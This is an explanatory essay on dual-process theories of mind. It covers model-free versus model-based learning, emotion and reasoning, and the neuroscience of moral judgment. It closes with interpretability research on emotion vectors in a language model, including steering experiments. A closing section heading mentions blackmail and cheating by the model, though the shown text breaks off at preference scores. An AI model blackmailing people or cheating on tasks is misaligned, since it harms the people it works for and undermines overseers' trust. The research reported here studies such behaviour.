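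Suppose all the estimated values start at 0.5, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. The player picks A, lands on the blue screen, the rarer result, and wins a reward of 1 there. The prediction error for the winning symbol is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its value rises to 0.75. The two methods lead to opposite choices for the next pick.

A model-free learner gives A credit for the win. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes how it can do this within a single trial. The learner keeps a record of recent choices, called an eligibility trace, so that a later reward can update the value of an earlier choice. If the win counts in full, A's value becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.75. B's value is still 0.5, so the learner picks A again.

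A model-based planner asks which symbol is more likely to lead back to the blue screen:

Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Q(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The planner therefore switches to B, which it did not choose and which has never paid anything. The methods also disagree after a loss on the rarer screen:

| What happened after choosing A | Model-free learner | Model-based planner |
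|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeats A | Repeats A |
| Usual screen, no win | Switches to B | Switches to B |
| Rarer screen, win | Repeats A | Switches to B |
| Rarer screen, no win | Switches to B | Repeats A |

One choice proves little, since a player might try B out of curiosity, so researchers look for the pattern over many trials.

### Both signals in the striatum

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had 17 adults play about 200 rounds in a brain scanner. Like a model-free learner, the players were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, but the effect of a win also depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen. The team then fitted a weighted average of the model-free and model-based values to each player's choices, and the median weight on the model-based value was 39%. With that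 weight, the player in the example would value A at 0.68 and B at 0.57, and would stay with A by a smaller margin than a purely model-free learner.

Activity in the ventral striatum fitted a mixture of model-free and model-based predictions. The researchers had expected a cleaner division, because theories of dopamine had treated this region as part of a model-free system. On those theories, its prediction errors should not have depended on whether a screen was usual or rare, even in people who took account of the difference when choosing. Players whose choices were more model-based also had more of the model-based signal in the ventral striatum. The vmPFC showed a similar but weaker mixture.

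The result does not prove that the same cells do both jobs. Activity in a scan can come from several sources, and the model-based part of the signal may not have come from dopamine. In a separate check of activity at the start of each trial, the model-based pattern was not significant across the group, although it was larger in players who planned more.

Daw and colleagues suggest that planning may help to train habits. The man who has heard about the cook might imagine the bad lunch so vividly that his stored value for the café falls before he eats there again. The two systems would then exchange information during learning, but each could still control behavior if the other were damaged, which would fit the evidence from rats. They would be separate mechanisms, but more closely coupled than if they only competed to control behavior.

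### Flying carpets and muddled players

The model-free part of the players' behavior may have come from planning with a mistaken idea of the game. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that such planning can look like partial reliance on habit.

According to *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they came to this idea by accident while trying to study habits. Their participants' choices fitted neither method, and they concluded that people had misunderstood the game. When they replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave a physical reason for the rare transitions, almost all the signs of model-free learning disappeared. On a 2018 poster with nearly the same title, Feher da Silva and Hare report that the median weight on the model-based value was 27% for 206 people in a replication of the original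 game, 76% for 21 people who heard a story about magic carpets, and 79% for 24 who heard one about spaceships. With a weight of 79%, the player in the example would switch to B.

The poster also describes simulated players who only planned. One kind learned quickly from the usual screen, with a learning rate of 0.8, and slowly from the rarer one, with a rate of 0.2. If all the values start at 0.5, a win on the usual screen raises the winning symbol's value to 0.9, which gives A a lead of 0.16 over B. A win on the rarer screen raises the value only to 0.6, which gives B a lead of 0.04. On average across the two cases, a win makes this planner more likely to repeat A, which the standard analysis counts as a sign of model-free learning.

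Part of the explanation may be that the stories encouraged people to plan who would otherwise have relied on habit, and the groups who heard the stories were small. But stored values can't easily explain one result from the spaceship game. The first choice could appear as different pictures with the same meaning, and a win affected the next choice about equally whether or not the pictures had changed. If people had stored a value for each picture, a win should have had less effect when the pictures changed.

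The two-step task is therefore weak evidence that people have a model-free system, though the rats still seem to have one. The balance between the two methods may also depend on the situation. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, used a two-stage task to test whether people can learn which method suits their environment, and concluded that the environment's demands do guide their choice.

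### Taking planning and habit apart

Collins and Cockburn think even a perfect version of the task would leave a problem, because neither habit nor planning is a single process. A planner has to recognize its situation, know what each action leads to, judge how good the results are, search among them and then act. If any of these steps fails, the planner's behavior can look like habit. A rat that keeps pressing the lever may have a strong habit, or it may have lost track of which food the lever delivers.

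Deliberation can also be mistaken for model-free learning. Someone who remembers only the last trial and follows the rule "repeat after a win, switch after a loss" looks model-free, but she is holding the rule and the last trial in working memory, which is usually associated with deliberation.

The two methods also share some steps. Both have to identify the situation and turn an event, such as eating a slice of apple, into an amount of reward. Damage to either step would harm both habit and planning. Planning can also use a stored value in place of its later steps, as a chess player does when she looks three moves ahead and then judges the position by experience.

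Experiments that interfere with people's choices have not settled how separate the two methods are. Stress, a second task and disruption of the prefrontal cortex can all reduce the model-based part of behavior in the two-step task, but Collins and Cockburn found hardly any manipulation that reduced only the model-free part. We would expect this pattern if planning were simply harder. The rat studies are more informative because they found that some damage affects habit and other damage affects planning.

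### Why habit is not the same as emotion

Neither equation has a term for feeling. Collins and Cockburn note that model-free and model-based methods are often linked to "hot" and "cold" decision-making, although nothing in the theory supports this. A person can plan revenge several moves ahead while enraged, or type a password from habit without feeling anything in particular.

Feelings could affect both methods by changing how much reward each assigns to an event, but the change usually affects behavior sooner in planning. Hunger makes an apple worth more, and a planner who knows where the apples are can use the new value at once. A model-free learner usually has to eat an apple while hungry before its stored value changes.

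In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls goes further and ties emotion to goal-directed action. He counts the state that a reward or punishment produces as an emotion only while the animal is acting to get the reward or avoid the punishment. In his account, an animal first learns that the sight of a fruit predicts a sweet taste, and the sight begins to produce an emotional state. Then it learns which action will get the fruit. The emotional state connects these two stages because it makes the fruit worth working for but leaves the animal free to try any action that might succeed. Rolls assigns the first stage mainly to the orbitofrontal cortex and the second to the anterior cingulate cortex.

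With enough practice, the sight of the fruit can trigger the action directly, through the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. The action then no longer depends on an emotional state, and Rolls says that people and animals performing such habits show few bodily signs of emotion, such as a faster heartbeat. A new driver may be frightened every time she joins a motorway, but after a thousand trips she joins it calmly while thinking about something else. If Rolls is right, grouping emotion with habit as the automatic half of the mind is a mistake.

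Part of this conclusion follows from his definition, which excludes habits. It also excludes the rat that freezes at a tone, because freezing is a fixed response instead of an action chosen to reach a goal. Many people would still call the rat afraid. But the claim that signs of emotion fade with practice is empirical, as is the finding that monkeys and people can reverse a preference after one disappointing result. Rolls takes this quick reversal to show that the emotion system is model-based. Daw's team uses that term differently, for reasoning through a sequence of steps, which a quick reversal does not require.

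Rolls treats reasoning as separate from the other ways we act. He describes five routes from an event to a response: reflexes, learned bodily reactions, habits, goal-directed action guided by emotion, and reasoning through several "if … then" steps. He thinks only reasoning needs something like grammar, to keep track of who does what to whom in a plan. People can also use reasoning to set their own goals. Evolution gave us rewards, such as sex and sweet food, that tended to spread our genes, but a person can decide through reasoning to have no children and devote herself to music.

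This part of his theory is closer than the rest to the old contrast between passion and reason. He expects emotion and reasoning to conflict, especially over immediate rewards, and suggests that natural selection keeps them about equally strong. But he proposes that rewards feel pleasant in the reasoning system too, which helps keep its goals from drifting too far from the inherited ones. The woman who chooses music presumably wants something that music offers. Hume could have accepted that example, because her reasoning might only have shown her how to satisfy one desire at the expense of another.

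### Are there two kinds of thinking at all?

The same question arises for a much broader family of theories. Many psychologists divide thinking into a fast, effortless, intuitive kind, called System 1 or Type 1, and a slow, effortful, deliberate kind, called System 2 or Type 2. Popular accounts often add that System 1 is emotional and System 2 is rational.

Güss and Powell (2026), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, collected nine such pairs of terms, including automatic and controlled, heuristic and analytic, and Freud's unconscious and conscious. Using a language model trained on scientific papers, they found that the definitions on each side were very similar in meaning, with scores from 0.73 to 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. They concluded that researchers keep renaming one idea. But they did not compare the fast side with the slow side, so the scores can't show that the model treated the two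 as different. Similar definitions also show only that psychologists describe thinking in similar ways, and they could all be wrong.

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that two-system theories were too vague to test properly, and that their supporters had not shown that the systems could work in isolation. In 2018 David Melnikoff and John Bargh called the division into two types a "convenient and seductive myth". They disputed the assumption that the features assigned to each type go together. A process may be conscious or unconscious, intended or unintended, efficient or demanding, and controllable or uncontrollable. These four features can combine in 16 ways, but a theory of two types needs most processes to fall into only two of them. Skilled typing is a counterexample, because the typist intends to write the word and can stop halfway through it, yet gives no thought to the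 individual keys.

Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich had already answered much of this in 2013. They agreed that the features do not always occur together, and said most were only typical of each type, as right-handedness is typical of people. They defined Type 2 thinking by its use of working memory, especially to imagine situations that are not real, and Type 1 processes as those that run on their own once something triggers them. They also preferred to speak of types instead of systems, because Type 1 processes come from many different systems in the brain.

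That defense works, but it leaves a much more modest theory. Type 1 now includes reflexes, habits, reading a familiar word and recoiling from a spider, which share little except that they can run without working memory. Neither type is defined by emotion, and a worried person may fill her working memory with the thing she dreads. Good evidence supports the claim that some thinking needs working memory and some does not. That claim describes a difference between tasks, and perhaps one shared resource, but it does not show that the mind has two parts.

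The distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 thinking doesn't match the distinction between model-free and model-based control. The rule "repeat after a win, switch after a loss" uses working memory but looks model-free. In 2015 Marcos Economides and colleagues found that model-based choices in the two-step task became automatic with training, so planning doesn't always require the effort that is supposed to characterize Type 2 thinking.

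### A planner trained without a model

A 2018 experiment shows that a division between two methods can disappear when one of them is used to train a network. Jane Wang and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, used a recurrent network, whose feedback connections let it carry information from one moment to the next. At each step, the network received what was on the screen, its last action and its last reward.

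The training method was model-free. It used prediction errors to adjust the network's weights slowly over many rounds of tasks with changing payoffs. Nobody gave the network the probabilities linking the first choice to what came next. The team then froze the weights, which ended the model-free learning. The network still adapted to new wins and losses because its activity carried a record of them.

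On a version of the two-step task, the network behaved like the model-based planner in the table, tending to switch after a win that followed a rare transition. Switching then had earned more reward during training, which therefore favored weights that produced it. The network's prediction errors also reflected this knowledge of the task, much as activity in the striatum had in Daw's players. Wang's team proposed that dopamine might train the prefrontal cortex in a similar way, so that it slowly becomes able to learn quickly by itself.

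The network's choices do not show that it represented the screens and calculated the odds. As Collins and Cockburn point out, a model-free learner can imitate planning if it treats a combination of events as a single situation. The network might have learned to choose B after choosing A, seeing blue and winning, which would be an elaborate habit. Finding out would require examining its internal activity. But anyone who assumed that a model-free training method must produce a model-free learner would have wrongly predicted the network's choice after a rare win.

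## Moral judgment as a test case

Moral judgment is a likely place to find feeling and reasoning separated, if they are separate anywhere. A woman wondering whether to tell a friend a painful truth may recoil from saying it and also work out that silence would do more harm. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, built the best-known theory of moral judgment on this contrast. He holds that an emotional process and a deliberative process tend to produce different moral answers. A designer who gives an AI agent a separate ethics module makes a similar assumption.

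### The switch and the footbridge

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can save them by hitting a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people approve of hitting the switch. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. One person still dies instead of five, but most people say pushing him is wrong.

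Philosophers looked for a principle that would justify both answers. One suggestion, inspired by Immanuel Kant, is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means to an end, while the person on the side track is merely in the way. But if the side track loops back, so that the trolley would still reach the five unless the one person's body stopped it, hitting the switch uses that person too, and most people still approve. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) proposed a psychological explanation instead: the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a stronger emotional response than the thought of hitting a switch.

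Greene developed this idea into a dual-process theory, in which automatic emotional responses drive typically deontological judgments, which forbid some acts even when they would do more good than harm. Controlled reasoning drives typically utilitarian judgments, which approve of a harmful act if it has the best consequences overall. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* describes a version of the theory that makes a fairly bold claim of mechanistic separation, assigning each step to a brain region. The vmPFC produces the strong feeling, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex deliberates. If feeling and deliberation favor different judgments, the anterior cingulate cortex detects the conflict and triggers more control. The feeling then determines the judgment unless deliberation overrides it.

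In each of two experiments in 2001, nine people judged 60 dilemmas in a brain scanner. Some had no moral content, such as whether to take a bus or a train. The researchers divided the moral ones into "personal" dilemmas, such as the footbridge or stealing one person's organs to save five others, and "impersonal" ones, such as the switch or keeping the money from a lost wallet. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that earlier scans had linked to emotion, and less in some areas linked to working memory. People were also slower to approve of a personal violation than to reject it, as if they first had to overcome a feeling.

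Both results are weaker than they look. One of the "emotional" areas was the posterior cingulate cortex, which also tracked the value of delayed money in Kable and Glimcher's study, so activity there is a poor sign of emotion. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) add that the scans compared different kinds of dilemma, so they did not show that approving and disapproving of the same act engaged different regions. In 2009, Jonathan McGuire and colleagues showed that the difference in speed came largely from a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone quickly rejected an act that had little to recommend it. Greene accepted the correction but replied that the dual-process theory does not depend on the division into personal and impersonal dilemmas.

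### Judging with a busy mind

Brain scans cannot show that deliberation causes utilitarian answers, so Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) tried to interfere with deliberation in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*. People judged moral dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and responding whenever they saw a 5, as Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* explains. The extra task slowed their utilitarian answers but not their deontological ones, as we would expect if only the utilitarian answers needed controlled reasoning. But it did not make utilitarian answers less common.

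Later experiments have had conflicting results on whether it can. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes several in which people gave fewer utilitarian answers while remembering digits or patterns of dots. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports no general effect of either a second task or time pressure. In its time-pressure test of about 1,100 people, those who had to hurry gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time, compared with 45.3% for those who had to wait. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what Greene's theory predicts.

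Pooling 68 published results of this kind, from about 14,000 people, gives an average effect in the predicted direction, but it is not statistically significant either. The effect is also not significant for personal dilemmas alone, where the theory should do best. If utilitarian answers usually required deliberation, obstructing it should have had a larger effect.

### Patients who approve of the sacrifice

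Studies of people with brain damage provide better evidence that emotion affects moral judgment. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) compared six people with damage to the vmPFC on both sides, 12 with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 12 healthy people. The vmPFC patients' intellects were largely intact, and other research suggests that such patients still know social and moral rules. But the six in this study did not sweat normally when shown disturbing pictures, and a psychologist rated five of them as severely lacking in empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

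Each person answered 50 questions of the form "Would you … in order to …?"

| Type of scenario | Number | Example | vmPFC patients compared with healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | A choice with no moral stakes | No significant difference |
| Impersonal moral | 11 | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and toward one | No significant difference |
| Personal, low conflict | 8 | Abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | No difference; the patients always said no |
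| Personal, high conflict | 13 | Smothering a baby to save a number of people | Odds of approval 4.7 times as high |

If healthy people approved 40% of the time, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that the patients approved about 76% of the time, which is less than twice as often. With only six patients, the difference from the healthy group was at the edge of statistical significance. However, the patients approved more often than either comparison group in all 13 high-conflict scenarios, and their odds of approval were 5.4 times those of people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

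The patients rejected the actions in the low-conflict scenarios like everyone else, even though volunteers had rated these scenarios just as emotional as the high-conflict ones. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules. A rule against harming people is enough to rule out abandoning a baby for convenience. If smothering the baby would save several people, that rule conflicts with a rule in favor of saving lives, and the patients lacked the feeling that normally helps settle such conflicts. The researchers concluded that the vmPFC is critical for an intuitive, emotional system but not for a conscious, rational one.

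Other findings show that this conclusion is too simple. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. Patients with vmPFC damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, even though this cost them money. Scientific American's *When morality is hard to like* argues that this doesn't fit a picture of them as emotionally dull calculators. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage weakens social emotions such as guilt but leaves people prone to anger when provoked. That is plausible, but it means the damage doesn't simply remove emotion.

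The patients also pay too little attention to what other people intended, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*. They may be lenient toward someone who tried and failed to poison another person, because nobody was hurt. Working out what someone meant to do is not an emotion, so this also suggests that the vmPFC contributes more than emotion.

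Damage to the hippocampus has the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that people with this damage approved of sacrifices less often than others did. They also sweated more during the task and said that they had followed their instincts. McCormick and colleagues propose that healthy people combine an aversion to harming someone with an imagined scene of the act's consequences. Patients with hippocampal damage have trouble imagining the scene, so the aversion dominates. On this account, the opposite effects don't show that the vmPFC feels and the hippocampus reasons, because damage to one cooperative process can cause opposite deficits, as with Plaut's network.

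### Is the utilitarian answer the reasoned one?

The philosopher Guy Kahane argues that trolley dilemmas don't separate what people conclude from how they reach the conclusion. In nearly all of them, the utilitarian answer is also the one most people find counterintuitive. Apparent signs of utilitarian reasoning might therefore be signs of going against an intuition of any kind.

In 2012 Kahane and colleagues added dilemmas in which the utilitarian answer was the intuitive one, such as whether to tell a lie that would prevent some harm. In that case, the deontological answer, refusing to lie, is counterintuitive. People found both utilitarian and deontological answers more difficult when they were counterintuitive, and both kinds of counterintuitive answer were associated with activity in part of the anterior cingulate cortex. The differences in brain activity depended mostly on whether an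 answer was intuitive, not on which moral theory it matched.

A person might also approve of pushing the stranger because the idea doesn't bother her much. *Cold or calculating?* reports that people who made counterintuitive utilitarian judgments had less activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex, near the vmPFC, and interprets this as a weaker aversion to harming others. By contrast, Patil and colleagues (2021) found across eight studies that people who reasoned better were more inclined toward utilitarian solutions but no less concerned about harm.

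Patil's group used process dissociation, which compares dilemmas where harming someone would do good overall with dilemmas where it would not. Someone who rejects harm in both cases gets a high deontological score, and someone who rejects it only when it does no good gets a high utilitarian one. These scores are more informative than a count of approvals. Quinlan and Cohen object that the method still assumes that each kind of thinking, once engaged, always produces its answer without error. If a person tried to maximize the good but made a mistake, the method would score her as if she had not tried. They are right about that, though an imperfect measure can still pick up a real tendency.

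The order in which people reach their answers is also a problem for Greene's account. In 2019, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for a first answer under time pressure while they held something in memory, then let them think for as long as they liked and answer again. When the final answer was utilitarian, the first had been too in more than 70% of cases. *Dual processes and moral conflict* presents three experiments suggesting that people who give the deontological answer are also intuitively sensitive to the utilitarian one. Both answers may therefore begin as intuitions of different strengths, since it takes little calculation to see that five deaths are worse than one.

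Even so, people do judge the switch and the footbridge differently. In 2022 Bago and colleagues published a test of the trolley dilemmas with about 27,000 people in 45 countries. In every group of countries they compared, people were less willing to approve of a killing that required physical force. In Western countries, force mattered more when the killer also used the victim as a means of saving the others, but the evidence for this combined effect was inconclusive elsewhere. The study shows that people almost everywhere react to force, but comparing their answers can't establish whether emotion produces that reaction.

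### Values for actions and values for outcomes

Researchers have since moved away from assigning moral judgment to emotional and rational brain areas. In *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, May, Workman and colleagues describe a shift toward models of brain development and learning. Greene's emphasis has also changed. Greene and Young (2020) describe their field as the study of how general brain systems work together on problems that we call moral for reasons outside neuroscience. They focus on how the brain represents value rather than looking for a distinct moral system.

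Cushman (2013) restated the dual-process theory as a distinction between a model-free process, which attaches a value to the action itself, and a model-based process, which attaches values to outcomes. A child who shoves others is scolded, gets shoved back and sees people cry, and eventually shoving feels bad in itself. On the footbridge, pushing then has a strongly negative value as an action, but its outcome has a positive value because it leaves four more people alive. Few people have been punished for hitting a railway switch, so in that case the judgment depends mostly on the outcome.

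Cushman and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2012 by asking volunteers to pretend to hurt someone, for example by hitting an experimenter's artificial leg with a hammer. The volunteers knew nobody would be hurt, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do it or made similar movements that didn't imitate violence. A negative value attached to the action would explain this. Vividly imagining a broken leg would too, but watching someone else swing the hammer should have prompted the same thought.

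In 2013, the psychologist Molly Crockett proposed a similar theory that also included the inborn tendency to approach rewards and withdraw from threats. She suggested that this tendency can cut planning short. A person considering the footbridge dilemma might stop thinking about killing the man before fully considering the five people his death would save. An aversion could therefore change the deliberation itself instead of competing with its result.

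The new theory is clearer than the old one, but it depends on model-free learning in people, for which the evidence is weak. Almost no one has experience of pushing a stranger off a bridge, so the learned value would have to carry over from very different acts, such as shoving someone on a playground. The new theory also no longer contrasts emotion with reason, since caring whether the five live is as much an affective state as horror at pushing the stranger.

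### Two appraisals and one judgment

When a terrible act would do a great deal of good, the brain has to reach one judgment based on both how terrible the act is and how much good it would do. These two considerations might compete until the stronger suppresses the weaker, or the brain might add them together. In the invented example below, negative numbers count against the act and positive numbers in favor of it.

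| Feeling about the act | Appraisal of the benefit | Result if the stronger side wins outright | Result if the brain adds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | +4 | +4 | +1 |
| −1 | +4 | +4 | +3 |
| −3 | +2 | −3 | −1 |

In the first two rows, both methods lead to approval. If the stronger side wins outright, the weaker feeling in the second row doesn't change the result. If the brain adds the two sides, that feeling makes approval more confident, so measuring how strongly people approve can help distinguish the theories.

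Hutcherson, Montaser-Kouhsari and colleagues (2015) compared these possibilities directly in *Emotional and Utilitarian Appraisals of Moral Dilemmas Are Encoded in Separate Areas*. Their 28 participants rated "evil deeds", such as forcibly removing a child's organs or torturing a terrorist, and "greater goods", such as saving other people. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the participants used one scale from extremely appalling to extremely appealing and another from extremely costly to extremely beneficial. They then rated how appropriate it would be to do a deed for the sake of a good. Because the researchers measured the two appraisals separately, they did not have to infer from a utilitarian answer that someone had been reasoning. This avoids much of the problem that Kahane, Quinlan and Cohen identified in earlier work.

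Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, the insula and part of the temporal lobe varied with the emotional appraisals, while activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction varied with the utilitarian ones. Activity toward the front of the vmPFC varied with the overall moral judgment. There was little sign that the emotional and utilitarian regions suppressed each other. The results fitted a model in which the brain makes the two appraisals independently and at the same time, and the vmPFC then combines them. In that model, moral judgment works much like choosing between snacks, where the vmPFC reflects both taste and health.

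Amitai Shenhav and Greene had found a similar arrangement in 2014. Amygdala activity tracked how bad a harmful act felt, while the vmPFC was more involved when people had to weigh everything together. Integration therefore has support from Greene's own laboratory as well as from researchers who were testing it against his theory.

Hutcherson's study is the best evidence in this field for separate inputs to moral judgment. But participants were told to make separate emotional and utilitarian appraisals, which could have encouraged a division that people don't usually make. Brain scans also can't show that a region is needed for an appraisal. And the "utilitarian" regions aren't a separate part of the brain for reasoning. One, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, became more active as the tarantula approached people's feet, and many researchers link another, the temporoparietal junction, to thinking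 about other people's minds. Judging how much good an act would do may depend on understanding the people it would help as well as on counting them.

If the vmPFC combines appraisals, as in this model, the patients' damage should disrupt the combination instead of removing an emotion part. This fits their neglect of intentions, which also have to be combined with the outcome. It does not by itself explain why they lean toward the utilitarian answer. Perhaps the benefit still affects their judgment because the question states it outright, so they can apply a simple rule about saving more lives, while an aversion to the act can affect judgment only through the vmPFC.

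In 2010 Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin. The volunteers became less willing to approve of harmful acts in emotionally charged dilemmas, but their judgments of impersonal dilemmas did not change. This is some evidence of interventional separation. But the drug might have either strengthened the aversion to harm or given the same aversion more weight in the final judgment, and the result fits both. For example, if the benefit of an act counts as +4 and the aversion as −3, doubling the aversion to −6 and counting it twice both give a total of −2.

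### Knowing without caring

People with psychopathy lack remorse and empathy, and they often exploit or harm others. People often describe them as knowing right from wrong but not caring. If so, psychopathy might show what remains when a person loses the part of the mind that supplies moral motivation but can still reason about morality.

Early evidence suggested that psychopaths didn't fully know right from wrong. In 1995 James Blair found that psychopathic offenders failed to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. They treated both as serious, possibly because they wanted to make a good impression. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues reduced this incentive by telling 109 prison inmates that half of the acts on a list were wrong only by convention. Inmates with higher overall psychopathy scores were no worse at identifying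 those acts.

The best-known support for the popular description is a 2010 paper by Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They compared moral judgments from 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. All three groups showed much the same pattern across personal and impersonal dilemmas. But a study with 14 psychopaths can easily miss a moderate difference, and this one tested what they knew much more directly than whether they cared.

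A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld gives a better estimate. It found that people with more psychopathic traits were slightly more willing to approve of sacrificing someone (a correlation of about 0.16) and did slightly worse on tests of moral reasoning (about 0.10). Even the larger correlation means that psychopathy scores account for less than 3% of the variation in people's judgments. The findings broadly support the claim that psychopaths know right from wrong, although their judgments aren't quite normal.

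This is hard to explain if moral judgment depends heavily on social emotion. The six vmPFC patients also lacked empathy and guilt, yet their judgments differed from other people's much more clearly than psychopaths' did. Perhaps psychopaths have learned which answers others expect. Or the vmPFC patients' unusual judgments may have come partly from a failure to combine considerations, not only from a loss of feeling.

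"Don't care" may also be too strong. In 2013 Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues scanned psychopathic offenders while they watched videos of one hand caressing or hurting another. Brain areas involved in the offenders' own actions and feelings responded less than the same areas did in other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, most of the difference disappeared. This does not prove that they were concerned, since someone might imagine a victim's pain without minding it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a missing empathy part, because these men seem to have a capacity that they do not ordinarily use.

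### Intuitions that learn

Greene compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well in familiar conditions, while the manual mode is slow but can handle new ones. The philosopher Peter Railton accepts that much of moral judgment is intuitive, but he thinks this comparison makes intuition seem too rigid. In a 2014 article, he argued that the brain's affective system learns from experience and builds a detailed model of what is likely to happen and how good or bad it would be.

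Railton draws on research with animals. A rat exploring a maze builds a map of the maze that doesn't depend on where the rat is standing, and combines this map with what it has learned about risk and reward. Railton thinks people build similar models of their social world. A teacher about to tease a pupil in front of the class may suddenly feel uneasy and stop. She might be unable to say why, but the feeling could reflect years of experience with embarrassed children, and it could be right. On this view, people can respond to good reasons through intuition, without deliberating.

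Railton applied the idea to trolley dilemmas by asking his students about new ones. In one, a bystander can save the five by beckoning to a man, who will then step into the trolley's path. Nobody pushes him, but most students disapproved. In another, a passenger can protect a crowded bus by pushing a man onto a suicide bomber, and most students approved. If they had been responding to a fixed alarm about pushing, they would have given the opposite answers. Railton suggests that the students were modeling what sort of person would do such a thing, and whether they could trust that person afterward. These were informal classroom polls, so they can suggest this explanation but not establish it.

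Intuitions learned from experience can be only as good as that experience. Someone who grows up among bigots may learn to feel uneasy around harmless strangers, and the feeling will seem as trustworthy to her as the teacher's does. Deliberation can correct it, for example if she notices that the strangers have never harmed her. New experiences with them can also correct it, often more thoroughly, because they change the expectations she has before she starts to deliberate.

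## Emotion and valence inside language models

A language model learns about emotions from examples, as Railton's teacher did, but all of its examples are in writing. It is first trained to predict how a text continues. An angry customer will continue a message differently from a satisfied one, so a model that tracks people's emotions will predict better. Developers then train the same network to write the part of a helpful assistant, where it can also use what it learned about emotions.

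In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. They found a direction in the model's activations for each of 171 emotion words. Steering along some of these directions changed the model's decisions, so the experiments can show whether an emotion can be strengthened or weakened without disturbing the model's reasoning.

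### From stories to vectors

The team started with a list of emotion words such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant getting an eviction notice. The team told the model not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the feeling through what the character did, said, thought and sensed.

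The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. They skipped the first 49 words or word pieces of each story, where the emotion might not be clear yet, and averaged the activations over the rest. Averaging again across all the stories for one emotion gave a single long list of numbers for that emotion.

These lists resembled one another because they all came from short stories, so the team subtracted the average across all the emotions from each list. Finally, to filter out patterns unrelated to emotion, the team recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions that together accounted for half of their variance, and removed those directions from the emotion vectors.

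Suppose, as an invented example, that activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and averaged (5, 4, 2) for the fear stories and (2, 3, 2) across all the emotions. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves (3, 1, 0). If neutral dialogues vary mostly in the second number, perhaps because it reflects how formal the writing is, the team sets that number to zero, which makes the fear vector (3, 0, 0). A new passage with activations (4, 9, 1) then scores 3 × 4 = 12 for fear, and would get the same score if it were less formal.

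The vectors respond to more than emotional words. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports a test in which a user mentions having taken Tylenol and only the dose changes. As the dose rises from safe to dangerous, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active.

The vectors also differ from one another in roughly the way people think emotions do. They varied most along a direction from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which accounted for 26% of the variance. The next direction accounted for 15%. Across the 45 of 171 emotions for which human ratings were available, positions along the first direction correlated at 0.81 with ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and positions along the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this very surprising,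 since a much simpler program might find a similar pattern in the emotion words alone. The match shows that the model has learned how people describe emotions, which it could do without being in a pleasant or unpleasant state.

### Bliss, blackmail and cheating

To test whether the vectors affect choices, the team gave the model pairs drawn from 64 activities and asked which it would prefer. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players based on their results against each other. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, compared with 1374 for formatting data into tables and 583 for helping to defraud elderly people. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

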